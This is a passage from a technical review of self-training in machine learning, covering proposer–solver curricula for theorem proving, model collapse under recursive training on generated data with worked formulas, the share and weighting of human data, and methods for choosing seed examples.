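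Bailey and colleagues ran this loop for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier work, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of statements it would eventually prove. The estimate for the complete system was 67.1 percent, 7 percent higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. The complete system also proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 statements that the ordinary method had never proved.

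Without the guide, the estimate fell to 65.5 percent. The difference is small but exceeds the 1.1 points of variation in the estimates. Over 80 percent of the generated problems eventually required a proof that at least one of several claims was true, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original statements. Their conclusions also grew to almost ten times the original length. The solver could prove more of these problems, but they helped less with the original ones.

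When the researchers also removed the unsolved statements from the proposer's prompt, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer still produced many problems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove the original statements. The human statements mattered more than the guide here. A frozen proposer that could still see the statements did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It did worse than a proposer that trained, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen one wrote.

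Bailey and colleagues measured success on the same statements that steer the curriculum, so their experiment does not show whether the benefit carries over to new ones. They also read generated problems during a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions so that it would give flawed problems lower scores. *J-Zero* (2026) also adds a judge to the proposer and solver, and describes the loop as starting from zero data. Counting only training examples would leave out any human work of the kind that Bailey and colleagues put into their guide.

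### When true answers help most

A curriculum also needs answers, and people may not have to supply them at every stage. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* compares training on a model's own verdicts with training on true ones, called oracle supervision. The problems are logic puzzles about people who each always lie or always tell the truth. A program generates the puzzles, so there is no proposer.

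The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five, and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. The table shows accuracy with different sources of verdicts in the two training stages.

| First stage, easier puzzles | Second stage, harder puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 31.0 |
| The model's own verdicts | The model's own verdicts | 44.8 |
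| True verdicts | The model's own verdicts | 48.0 |
| The model's own verdicts | True verdicts | 53.3 |
| True verdicts | True verdicts | 53.3 |

Giving the model true verdicts only in the second stage worked as well as giving them in both stages. Giving them only in the first stage left the model 5.3 points behind. The second stage used harder puzzles, on which the model's own verdicts were probably less reliable, so the gap could be due to difficulty rather than timing.

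True verdicts in the final round still helped when every stage used only the easier puzzles. Two rounds of training on the model's own verdicts reached 43.3 percent, while one round on its own verdicts followed by one on true verdicts reached 53.2 percent. The results for the model's own verdicts are the best from several confidence thresholds, so the comparison, if anything, understates the benefit of true verdicts.

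Larger models needed true verdicts less. In another version, the model criticised and revised its own solutions and trained on the corrections. The 12B model rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, almost matching the 53.6 percent it reached with a round of true verdicts. The 4B model reached 42.2 percent, compared with 46.6 percent with true verdicts, and the 1B model did not improve. R-Few shows a similar pattern, with full human data well ahead on the 4B model and about level on the 8B model. Each comparison covers only two or three sizes from one family of models, and puzzles with exact answers are a favourable case. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts about more open-ended questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 1.6 points.

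## How much human data to keep in the training mix

R-Few uses its human questions in several ways at once, so its results can't isolate the effect of keeping human data in the mix. A simpler loop can isolate it by training the model in each round on its own output plus a share of human data, with no checker. Without enough human data, such a loop can collapse, losing accuracy or variety. The experiments on checkers showed that filtering the output can replace some human data, but most of the results below concern unfiltered output.

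### A normal distribution that learns from its own samples

The simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose human data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ², and starts with μ = 0 and σ² = 1. In each round, the program collects *n* = 100 points. A share *a* of them are fresh human data, and the model generates the rest. The program then sets μ to the average of the points and σ² to their average squared distance from that average.

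Let *M* be the expected value of μ², which is the expected squared error of the mean, and let *V* be the expected value of σ². From one round to the next,

$$M_{t+1}=(1-a)^2M_t+\frac{a+(1-a)V_t}{n},\qquad V_{t+1}=a+(1-a)(V_t+M_t)-M_{t+1}$$

In the first equation, the human points average zero, so including them multiplies the old error of the mean by 1 − *a*. The last term is the chance error from drawing only *n* points. The second equation uses the rule that a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average.

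Moving *M*<sub>t+1</sub> to the left shows that *V* + *M* starts at 1 and stays there. Any variance that the model loses reappears as error in its mean. With no human data, the equations reduce to

$$V_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac1n\right)V_t$$

Points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, and each round uses this narrower spread as the true one. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1 percent a round, to 0.37 after 100 rounds.

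With human data, *M* settles where the two sides of its equation balance. Substituting *V* = 1 − *M* gives

$$V_\infty=1-\frac{1}{na(2-a)+1-a}$$

| Human share | Expected variance after 100 rounds | In the long run | Long-run squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

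One human data point in each round prevents complete collapse, and five preserve most of the variance. Going from 50 to 100 makes almost no difference.

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. With no human data, about half the runs have a variance below 0.13 after 100 rounds, and a minority with higher variance raise the average to 0.37. Each run eventually narrows to a single point, which depends on the random seed. Across many runs, these end points have the same variance as the original distribution.

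### Fresh human data and a reused set

The results are worse if the same human points return in every round. Let *s*² be the variance of the reused points around their own average. In the long run, the model's mean fluctuates around that average instead of around the true mean, and its expected variance settles at

$$s^2\times\frac{na(2-a)}{na(2-a)+1-a}$$

| Human points in each round | Long-run variance, fresh | Long-run variance, reused |
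|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 5 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 100 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A single reused human example has no spread, so the model collapses onto it. Averaged over possible choices of that example, the variance after 100 rounds is 0.37, the same as with no human data. When a set of human examples is reused, the choice of examples keeps affecting the model however long the loop runs.

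Fitting the model to five human points alone would give an expected variance of 0.80. Mixing in generated points raises this to 0.91 if the human points are fresh each time, because the model's output carries some information from earlier human draws. If the five human points are always the same, mixing lowers the variance to 0.73, because the generated points add noise and no new information. Reusing the same human points does little harm when the set is large, as the last row shows.

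### Keeping or discarding old data

The best-known collapse results come from loops that discard old data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied full replacement, in which each model trains only on samples from the previous one, with the same number of samples each time. For a normal distribution, the fitted variance goes to zero, as in the first row of the first table.

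Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, in which every round adds new model output to all the earlier data, including the original human set. For linear regression, they proved that the error after *t* rounds of accumulation is the first model's error multiplied by

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

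The batch added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise enters the squared error with a weight of 1/*i*². Under replacement, each round adds the full noise again. An intermediate case discards the human data but trains on a larger synthetic set each round. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Rounds | Replacement | Growing synthetic set | Accumulation |
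|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The larger training set therefore explains only part of accumulation's advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Replacement raised the error on held-out stories, a growing synthetic set raised it more slowly, and accumulation kept it level or lowered it. For a face-image generator, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the images lost details such as glasses.

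GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. In research on model collapse, "real" often means data from the test distribution, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, added fresh human data to an accumulating set and fitted a normal distribution to everything, without marking which points were human. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is the human share of the batch added in round *t*, they proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

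$$\sum_t a_t\times(\text{share of all data that batch } t \text{ makes up})=\infty$$

With equal batches, the second factor is roughly 1/*t*, so any constant human share is enough. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(*t* + 2) works, but 1/√*t* shrinks too fast.

Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If people supply more than half of each batch, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the total number of points, as it would with human data alone. If the human share, *a*, is below half, the squared error falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−2*a*</sup>. Halving it then takes 32 times as much data at a human share of 10 percent, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 1 percent.

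The error can also rise before it falls. In an example that started with 20 human points and added ten points a round, the error rose by 25 percent with a human share of 10 percent and by 62 percent with a share of 1 percent. With no new human data, it rose by 74 percent and stayed there.

### A stable mixture and a permanent loss

Discarding old model output need not cause collapse if the human data stay. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, kept one human set in every round and added λ generated examples for each human one. Assuming unlimited samples, they proved that the loop returns to the best available model if

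$$\lambda(1+q)<\tfrac12$$

Here *q* is zero if a model of this type can represent the data perfectly, and grows as the best possible fit gets worse. Even with *q* = 0, the guarantee covers only mixtures that are less than one third synthetic. If *q* = 0 and λ = 0.25, the distance from the best model shrinks to at most about a third of its previous size in each round. The theorem also requires the first model to be close enough to the best one, but gives no specific distance. With finite samples, the model stays near the best one instead of reaching it.

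The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Bertrand and colleagues retrained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on two image datasets. With equal numbers of real and generated images (λ = 1), training remained stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, but on a set of faces it was stable only when λ was below 0.5.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a single round of linear regression. A share *p* of the *N* training examples comes from a synthetic source whose answers differ systematically from the truth by an average squared amount *c*². With *d* inputs and noise of variance σ², the test error is approximately

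$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{N}+p^2c^2$$

More data shrink the first term but not the second, hence the claim that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse. But the added error can be small. If *c*² equals σ², a 1 percent share adds only 0.0001σ². With 100 inputs, the ordinary error doesn't fall to that level until there are a million training examples. With a 10 percent share, the two errors are equal at 10,000 examples.

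The result also assumes that the synthetic source never improves. When Dohmatob and colleagues let each new model generate the next round's synthetic data, mixed with real data, the long-run error became

$$\frac{1}{1-p^2}\times\frac{\sigma^2d}{N}$$

The permanent term disappears. When half the data is synthetic, the error is one third higher than with the same amount of entirely real data. But if the real share approaches zero, the error grows in every round, as it does when synthetic data replaces real data.

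By this formula, the half-synthetic mixture should do better than its real half alone, which would double the error. In their five-round experiment, the mixture did worse, possibly because the formula applies to fresh real data and the experiment may have reused one set. If so, the generated data would only add noise, as in the normal-distribution example.

### What each result counts as collapse

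These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they keep different data and measure different things.

| Work | Real data | Model output | Meaning of collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | First round only | Replaced each round | Variance and rare cases vanish | Collapse |
| Bertrand and colleagues | One set, reused | Replaced each round | The model moves away from the best available one | Stable under the stated conditions |
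| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | First set, kept | All kept | Error grows without limit | Bounded error |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, one round | Fixed share of a growing set | One source of fixed quality | More data stop reducing the error | Permanent loss |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound on error still allows a model to get 64 percent worse and stay there. Dohmatob and colleagues count a plateau as collapse even if the model remains accurate enough to use.

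Whether a self-training loop seems stable can depend on the statistic used to judge it, even when the loop is simple. Bertrand and colleagues also analysed a normal distribution trained only on its own samples, but calculated the variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This removes the usual downward bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. Yet almost every run still collapses, and the average stays at 1 only because a few runs have a very large variance. When *n* = 100, the expected standard deviation falls by about 0.25 percent a round, while the expected squared error of the mean grows by 0.01 a round without limit. That error can't exceed 1 when the variance is calculated by dividing by *n*.

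Variance may also be the wrong thing to watch. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, point out that variance usually takes an extremely large number of rounds to vanish. In the normal-distribution example with 10,000 points a round, the expected variance would take about 6,900 rounds to halve. Their image generators failed much sooner, by copying their training images instead of making new ones. Models that started with 32,768 real images and then trained only on generated ones made new pictures at first, but were only copying after several rounds. With 1,024 images, the copying began in the first round. How much a model copied was closely related to how tightly its training images clustered together, and much less closely to their overall variance.

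### The best weight on human labels

If every round includes some new human data, a designer can choose how heavily to weight it. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) studies this choice in linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. In each round, every training input gets one fresh human label and one label from the previous model. The next model trains on a weighted average of the two, with weight *w* on the human label.

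Suppose that noise in a single set of labels causes an error of 1 in the fitted model. The new labels then contribute *w*² + (1 − *w*)², and the error inherited from the previous model contributes (1 − *w*)² times its old size. In the long run, the error from noise settles at

$$c(w)=\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{w(2-w)}$$

| Weight on human labels | Long-run error from noise |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 |
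| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 |

The minimum is at a weight of about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Any weight between one third and one does better than using only the current human labels, because the synthetic labels preserve information from earlier ones. Garg and colleagues assume that the old labels are no longer available, for legal reasons, for example. If they were available, averaging them directly would work better, because the noise in the average would keep shrinking.

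The best weight on human data, *w*, depends on the setting. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, it lies between 0.5 and 1 in the cases solved. It rises with the strength of the true pattern relative to the noise, and approaches 1 under a very heavy penalty. If every round reuses the same human labels, the error from noise becomes 1/(*w*(2 − *w*)), which is lowest at *w* = 1, so adding synthetic labels only makes the model worse.

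### Rare outcomes

Average error can be low even as rare cases disappear. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. If it is absent and generated data fully replaces the training data each round, a model that copies the observed frequencies could never produce it again, while fresh human data could bring it back. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore estimates the probability of such losses over a limited number of rounds, with fixed amounts of fresh and generated data in each.

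Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that an earlier bound underestimated the human data needed because it measured errors with ordinary Euclidean distance. Take two distributions over *K* outcomes, one uniform over the first half and the other uniform over the second. They have nothing in common, but their Euclidean distance is only 2/√*K*, or 0.02 for 10,000 outcomes. The Fisher-Rao distance between distributions *p* and *q* is

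$$d(p,q)=\arccos\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_iq_i}\Big)$$

For these two distributions, it equals π/2, its largest possible value, however many outcomes there are.

Marchi and colleagues describe an accumulating loop by

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\tau(\theta)-\theta+\mu(\theta_0-\theta)+\varepsilon$$

where θ holds the model's probabilities, θ₀ holds the human ones, μ is the number of human examples per synthetic example, and ε is training error. The function τ describes sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likelier outcomes. To guarantee an error of order 1/*K*, the Euclidean analysis asked for a ratio μ that grows in proportion to *K*. The Fisher-Rao analysis asks for growth slightly faster than *K*<sup>2.5</sup>.

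Their proof needs this much human data, but the loop itself may need far less. Suppose people produce 100 outcomes equally often, the temperature is 1 and there is no training error. The theorem then requires at least 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. But τ(θ) equals θ in this case, so the equation reduces to μ(θ₀ − θ), and the model converges to the human distribution for any positive μ.

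Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 exaggerates small differences, so human data become necessary. Near the uniform distribution, those differences fade only if μ, the ratio of human to synthetic examples, exceeds 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, or one human example for every four synthetic ones, regardless of the number of outcomes. The Fisher-Rao analysis corrects a misleading measure of error, but it does not show that loops with less human data would fail.

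### Synthetic shares up to 50 percent in language models

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested different mixes of original and model-written data on Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned each model on existing data for a task, then had it write new examples. Next, they replaced 10 to 50 percent of the original training data with these unfiltered examples and fine-tuned again. These are the scores for the 6.9-billion-parameter model after one round, with three random seeds per condition.

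| Task | 0% synthetic | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 58.3 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Mathematics | 24.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20 percent synthetic data is safe and that performance falls faster beyond 30 percent. They say that scores at 20 percent stay within 3 percent of the original, but this is true only for everyday knowledge and reading comprehension. Scores fell by 3.5 percent on factual questions, 5 percent on mathematics and 7 percent on programming. The 7 percent drop in programming is 1.3 points, or about two problems on a 164-problem test.

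The paper also contradicts itself. For mathematics with 30 percent synthetic data, the table above gives 19.3 after the first round, but the results for repeated rounds give 23.8 for the same model at the same point. If 19.3 is correct, the model's accuracy and the reliability of its confidence both got worse in the first round, which conflicts with another of the paper's main findings, that confidence becomes less reliable before accuracy falls.

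The guidance on model size has a similar problem. At 30 percent synthetic data, the smallest model lost 38 percent of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16 percent. Du and colleagues use such results to derive a formula for the safe share of synthetic data. The formula gives about 16 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model, but they give 27 percent in their text.

Even the general pattern of losses could come from harmful synthetic examples, missing original ones, or both. The amount of original data fell as the synthetic share rose, and the study didn't train models on the remaining original data alone for comparison. Mathematics scores may have fallen so much because a model that solves only a quarter of the test problems probably wrote many wrong solutions. Filtering out wrong solutions would change that result without changing the synthetic share.

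### Why no single percentage carries over

The same share of human data can represent very different amounts of information. In the normal-distribution example with fresh data and replacement, the long-run variance depends almost entirely on *k*, the number of human points in each round. When the human share is small, the long-run variance is roughly 2*k*/(2*k* + 1) of the original. A 1 percent share therefore preserves 0.66 of the variance when each round has 100 points and 0.995 when it has 10,000. A single human point among 10,000, a share of 0.01 percent, preserves 0.67.

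The amount of human data needed also depends on whether the loop accumulates data. Suppose a loop starts with 100 human points and adds 100 generated ones in each of 99 rounds. Human data then make up 1 percent of the set, but a bound proved by Turgeman and Tirer implies that the expected variance stays at or above 0.98.

Published figures also refer to different things. The 0.618 in Garg and colleagues' result is a weight, and their training data always contain equal numbers of human and synthetic labels. R-Few's 1 and 5 percent are shares of a collection of human questions, and cannot alone be used to determine how much of the solver's training those questions make up.

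The synthetic share of the training data in *STaR* depends on what is counted. The model wrote all the reasoning that *STaR* added to its training set, while people supplied the questions and the answer key. The share is therefore 100 percent if counted by who wrote the reasoning and zero if counted by who wrote the questions. Du and colleagues nevertheless put it at about 15 percent and cite it as evidence that current practice is safe.

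## How to choose seed examples

*Helping Editors Choose Better Seed Sets for Entity Set Expansion* (Vyas, Pantel and Crestan, 2009) studies which seed examples to choose for programs that grow lists of names for search engines. It describes a seed set by three properties. Prototypicality is how typical the seeds are of their category. Ambiguity is whether they have other meanings, as "Rose" and "Iris" do in a list of women's names. Coverage is how much of the category the seeds represent together.

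Human editors generally chose seed sets that performed well below the average random set. Removing the right seeds from a set improved R-precision by up to 46 percent on average. R-precision is the share of correct names among the first *R* on the grown list, where *R* is the number of names in the complete correct list. Identifying the right seeds to remove would usually require that complete list, so 46 percent is best read as an upper limit. Automatic methods that removed ambiguous and other error-prone seeds improved R-precision by up to 34 percent. In *Semi-Automatic Entity Set Refinement* (Vyas and Pantel, 2009), most errors in the grown lists were systematic and often came from ambiguous seeds, so removing one seed can prevent many errors.

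People sometimes choose seeds well, though. In McIntosh and Curran's experiments, seeds chosen by experts clearly beat the average random set with one of two algorithms, even though the random sets were drawn from vetted words, which someone starting a new list does not have. Eisner and Karakos compared hand-picked seed pairs with 200 unvetted candidate pairs for each of six ambiguous words. The carefully hand-picked pairs ranked about 35th on average, well above the middle.

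### One labelled image per class

An experiment with images shows how much the typicality of seed examples can matter. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of self-training that updates its pseudo-labels continually instead of in separate rounds. The program makes two copies of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted. If the model gives a class a probability of at least 0.95 on the slightly altered copy, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the model learns to predict it from the distorted copy. The labelled images stay in training throughout, so the seeds also serve as anchor examples.

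Sohn and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with only one labelled image per class. They drew four random seed sets and trained four models on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 85.3 percent, with a median of 64.3. It varied much less among models trained on the same seed set, from 61 to 67 percent for one set and from 68 to 75 percent for another. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the choice of seed set rather than the random seed used in training.

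With four labelled images per class, the error rate had a standard deviation of 3.35 points across five different seed sets. The random seed alone could explain this whole spread, because five runs on a single seed set with different random seeds gave error rates of 5.5, 6.2, 9.4, 10.9 and 13.3 percent, a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With 25 labelled images per class, the random seed mattered much less, and the standard deviation across seed sets was only 0.33 points.

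Sohn and colleagues tested whether typicality explained the differences between the smallest sets. They took an existing ranking of the training images from most to least representative, divided it into eight equal groups, and drew one image per class from each group.

| Group that supplied the ten seed images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most typical | 78% (median), 84% (best) |
| Middle of the ranking | 65% |
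| Least typical | 10% |

Guessing among ten classes would achieve 10 percent. However, each group supplied only one seed set, and the images may have differed in ways other than typicality. Random images can also produce good results, since the best run from them slightly outperformed the best run from the most typical images.

As Sohn and colleagues acknowledge, this ranking is impractical for choosing seeds because it came from training many models on all the labels. The experiment also guaranteed one image from each of the ten classes. Someone who picked ten unlabelled images at random from equally common classes would miss 3.5 classes on average and get all ten only about once in 2,750 attempts.

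### Typicality and coverage with few labels

Without labels, a program can use an embedding, in which a neural network places similar examples close together, to estimate how typical each example is and how well a set of examples covers the data. Typical examples lie in dense regions, but good coverage requires examples from different regions, so these aims can conflict when there are only a few labels.

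Suppose 100 examples lie on a line, with 60 near 0, 30 near 4 and 10 near 10, and people can label only two of them. The table compares three selection rules. Farthest-point sampling starts with one example and repeatedly adds the example whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away.

| Rule | Chosen examples | Share of examples within 1 of a chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from the densest region | Both near 0 | 60% |
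| Farthest-point sampling, starting near 0 | Near 0 and 10 | 70% |
| Cover the most new examples within a radius of 1 | Near 0 and 4 | 90% |

Picking only from the densest region ignores two groups. Farthest-point sampling uses its second label on the smallest group, which may consist of outliers like the ones that failed in the *FixMatch* test. With a third label, both farthest-point sampling and the radius rule reach every group, so the conflict lessens as the seed set grows. But the radius rule needs a suitable radius. With a radius of 5, one example near 4 would also count as covering the group near 0, even if the two groups belonged to different classes.

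Researchers in active learning, which studies what people should label next, have found that the best selection rule depends on the number of labels. A common rule is to label the examples the current model is least certain about. According to *Fermat ProbCover* (2026), this often fails to beat random selection when labels are few, because a model trained on so few examples can't reliably estimate its own uncertainty. Methods that pick representative examples can do better at that stage, and some choose the whole set before anyone labels anything.

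Coverage rules often work best with small to medium numbers of labels, and uncertainty rules usually work best later. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) attributes this change to changes in the main source of a model's error as labels accumulate. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland point out in *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) that the number of labels at which the best rule changes differs between problems. Their method combines the two kinds of rule, moving gradually from coverage to uncertainty. It matched or beat the best existing methods in nearly all their tests.

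These results only partly apply to self-training. Active learning aims to make a model accurate by training it on the chosen labels, but a seed set must also lead to good pseudo-labels in later rounds.

### Farthest-point sampling for a language model

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied farthest-point sampling to a self-training loop for language models. The seeds were 2,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. After training on these pairs, the model wrote two answers to each new prompt, ranked them itself and trained on the rankings.

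To choose the 2,000 seeds from about 60,000 prompts, the program runs each prompt through the model once and takes the internal state at the last token as its embedding. It then applies farthest-point sampling to these embeddings. This takes about 120 million distance calculations, which is little compute compared with training, and needs no preference labels for the prompts it leaves out.

Chu and colleagues report that this reduced the variance of the results by about 40 percent compared with random seeds. That lowers the standard deviation by about 23 percent, for example from 4.0 to 3.1 points. They do not say how many runs they compared. If the scores are normally distributed, a reduction of this size would need about 60 runs with each method to be statistically significant, so the figure is weak evidence unless they ran the loop many times.

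The average results also changed little, possibly because 2,000 random prompts already cover most of the collection. Mistral-7B was not sensitive to the sampling method, and LLaMA-3-8B did slightly better with farthest-point sampling. A test with 20 or 50 seeds would show more clearly whether farthest-point sampling helps.

A separate experiment suggests that the scores may be too noisy to reveal small differences between sampling methods. Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the seed preference labels. Mistral's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 fell from 26.9 to 19.7 percent, but LLaMA's rose from 33.3 to 43.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the wrong labels kept LLaMA from overfitting to its small seed set. Without repeated runs, chance could also explain the result.

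### Growing 200 classifiers and keeping one

Instead of predicting which seeds will work, Eisner and Karakos ran the loop from many seeds and looked for signs of success. Their procedure for an ambiguous word *t*, such as "drug", has five steps:

1. List possible seed pairs (*x*, *y*). Each word must occur with *t* in at least five sentences, and the two must never occur in the same sentence. One may not occur with *t* nine or more times as often as the other.
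2. Rank the pairs by how strongly both words are associated with *t*, and keep the top 200, with no word in more than 60 of them.
3. Grow a classifier from each pair with a version of Yarowsky's algorithm.
4. Grow ten more classifiers from each pair, each on a random resample of the sentences.
5. Score the 200 original classifiers and keep the one with the highest score.

The association in step 2 is the pointwise mutual information

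$$\mathrm{MI}(t,x)=\log\frac{c(t,x)\,N}{c(t)\,c(x)}$$

where *c* counts the sentences that contain the given word or words and *N* is the total number of sentences.

The score in step 5 combines three kinds of evidence, none of which requires labels for *t*:

- Agreement measures how closely a classifier's labels match those of the other 199. The measure is −log(*p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of sentences and *p* is the probability of an equally close match by chance. A classifier that gives almost every sentence the same sense scores low, because it would match many others by chance.
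- Robustness is the average agreement with the ten classifiers grown from the same seeds on resampled sentences.
- Confidence is the average strength of the rules that decide the labels, after subtracting the part that comes only from favouring the more common label.

Eisner and Karakos used four versions of agreement, which gave different amounts of extra weight to close matches, so the score is a weighted sum of six numbers. To set the weights, they needed words for which they could measure each classifier's true accuracy. One way they did this was to use "plant" and "tank", with 4,000 hand-labelled examples each. They grew classifiers from 200 seed pairs for each word and fitted the weights so that the score best predicted the classifiers' accuracy.

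The other version used artificial words and no human labels. For example, the program replaced both "death" and "page" with "death-page" and treated the original word as the correct sense. Eisner and Karakos made 12 such words and discarded two for which no seed pair beat the baseline. One of the discarded words was "alcohol-trafficking", whose parts both relate to the narcotic sense of "drug". In both versions, they then applied the same weights to new words.

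The test covered six words, using 14 million words of Canadian parliamentary debate. The French translation showed the intended sense, such as "médicament" or "drogue" for "drug". For comparison, each word also had two hand-picked pairs, one casual and one careful. Choosing the casual pair from the list of 200 took about two minutes. Choosing the careful pair took up to ten minutes and included looking at labelled sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

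| Seed pair | drug | duty | land | language | position | sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 51.1 |
| Casually hand-picked | 56.5 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 75.8 |
| Carefully hand-picked | 62.1 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 87.9 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 79.5 |
| Highest agreement | 72.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 77.1 |
| Highest robustness | 76.1 | 86.2 | 71.7 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 88.8 | 81.9 |
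| Highest confidence | 66.9 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 80.2 |
| Combined score, artificial words | 70.4 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 89.7 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Combined score, "plant" and "tank" | 76.1 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 89.9 | 84.7 |
| Best of 200 | 76.1 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 85.5 |

Both combined scores chose better seeds than either hand-picked pair on all six words. These 24 comparisons overlap because they involve the same six words, but even the better hand-picked pair was significantly worse each time. The margins ranged from 1.8 to 19.6 points. The combined score tuned on "plant" and "tank" found the best of the 200 pairs for four of the six words.

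For "drug", the worst pair was "traffickers" and "trafficking". Both words indicate the narcotic sense, so the program had no seed word for the medical sense. The careful pair, "alcohol" and "costs", reached 62.1 percent accuracy. Replacing "costs" with "medical" produced the best pair and raised accuracy by 14 points, to 76.1 percent. The version tuned on artificial words chose "alcohol" and "found", which reached 70.4 percent.

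Growing 13,200 classifiers for six words took about three hours on 40 machines. That is practical for decision lists, but growing 11 large language models from each of 200 seed sets would take far too much compute. A designer could score fewer candidate seed sets or use a smaller model, but a seed set that suits a small model may not suit a large one.

### Regression and graph ranking

Predicting the quality of a seed takes less computation than running the loop on it. Kozareva and Hovy (2010), in *Not All Seeds Are Equal*, trained a regression model to do this for a program that collects members of a category from text. Ehara, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding seed selection in bootstrapping*, point out that Kozareva and Hovy showed how accurately they could predict their measures of seed quality, but not how well the loop worked with the seeds that the model rated highest.

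The eigenvector argument suggests another method, since the final ranking from one long run shows where the loop tends to drift. In *HITS-based Seed Selection and Stop List Construction for Bootstrapping* (Kiso, Shimbo and colleagues, 2011), a person looks at the top of this ranking. If the top items belong to the intended category, they become the seeds. Otherwise they go on a stop list of items that the program must not add, and people choose the seeds in the usual way.

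In the earlier example with animals and cars, the long-run ranking is "jaguar", then "Ford" and "BMW", then "cat" and "dog". Someone collecting cars would use the top three as seeds, while someone collecting animals would put them on the stop list. Blocking "jaguar" would leave it off the animal list, but it would also remove the program's only link from animals to cars.

Kiso and colleagues tested the seeds on the most frequent sense of nine ambiguous nouns. They compared seven top-ranked examples with 1,000 random sets of seven correct examples, running the loop for five rounds with each set. They measured mean average precision, which is high when correct items come early in the final list.

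| Word | Random seeds, average | Standard deviation | Top-ranked seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | 44.5 | 15.1 | 72.2 |
| interest | 64.9 | 8.3 | 75.3 |
| bank | 74.8 | 6.5 | 84.8 |
| paper | 75.2 | 4.1 | 75.2 |
| degree | 69.4 | 3.0 | 62.4 |
| All nine words | 68.4 | – | 74.2 |

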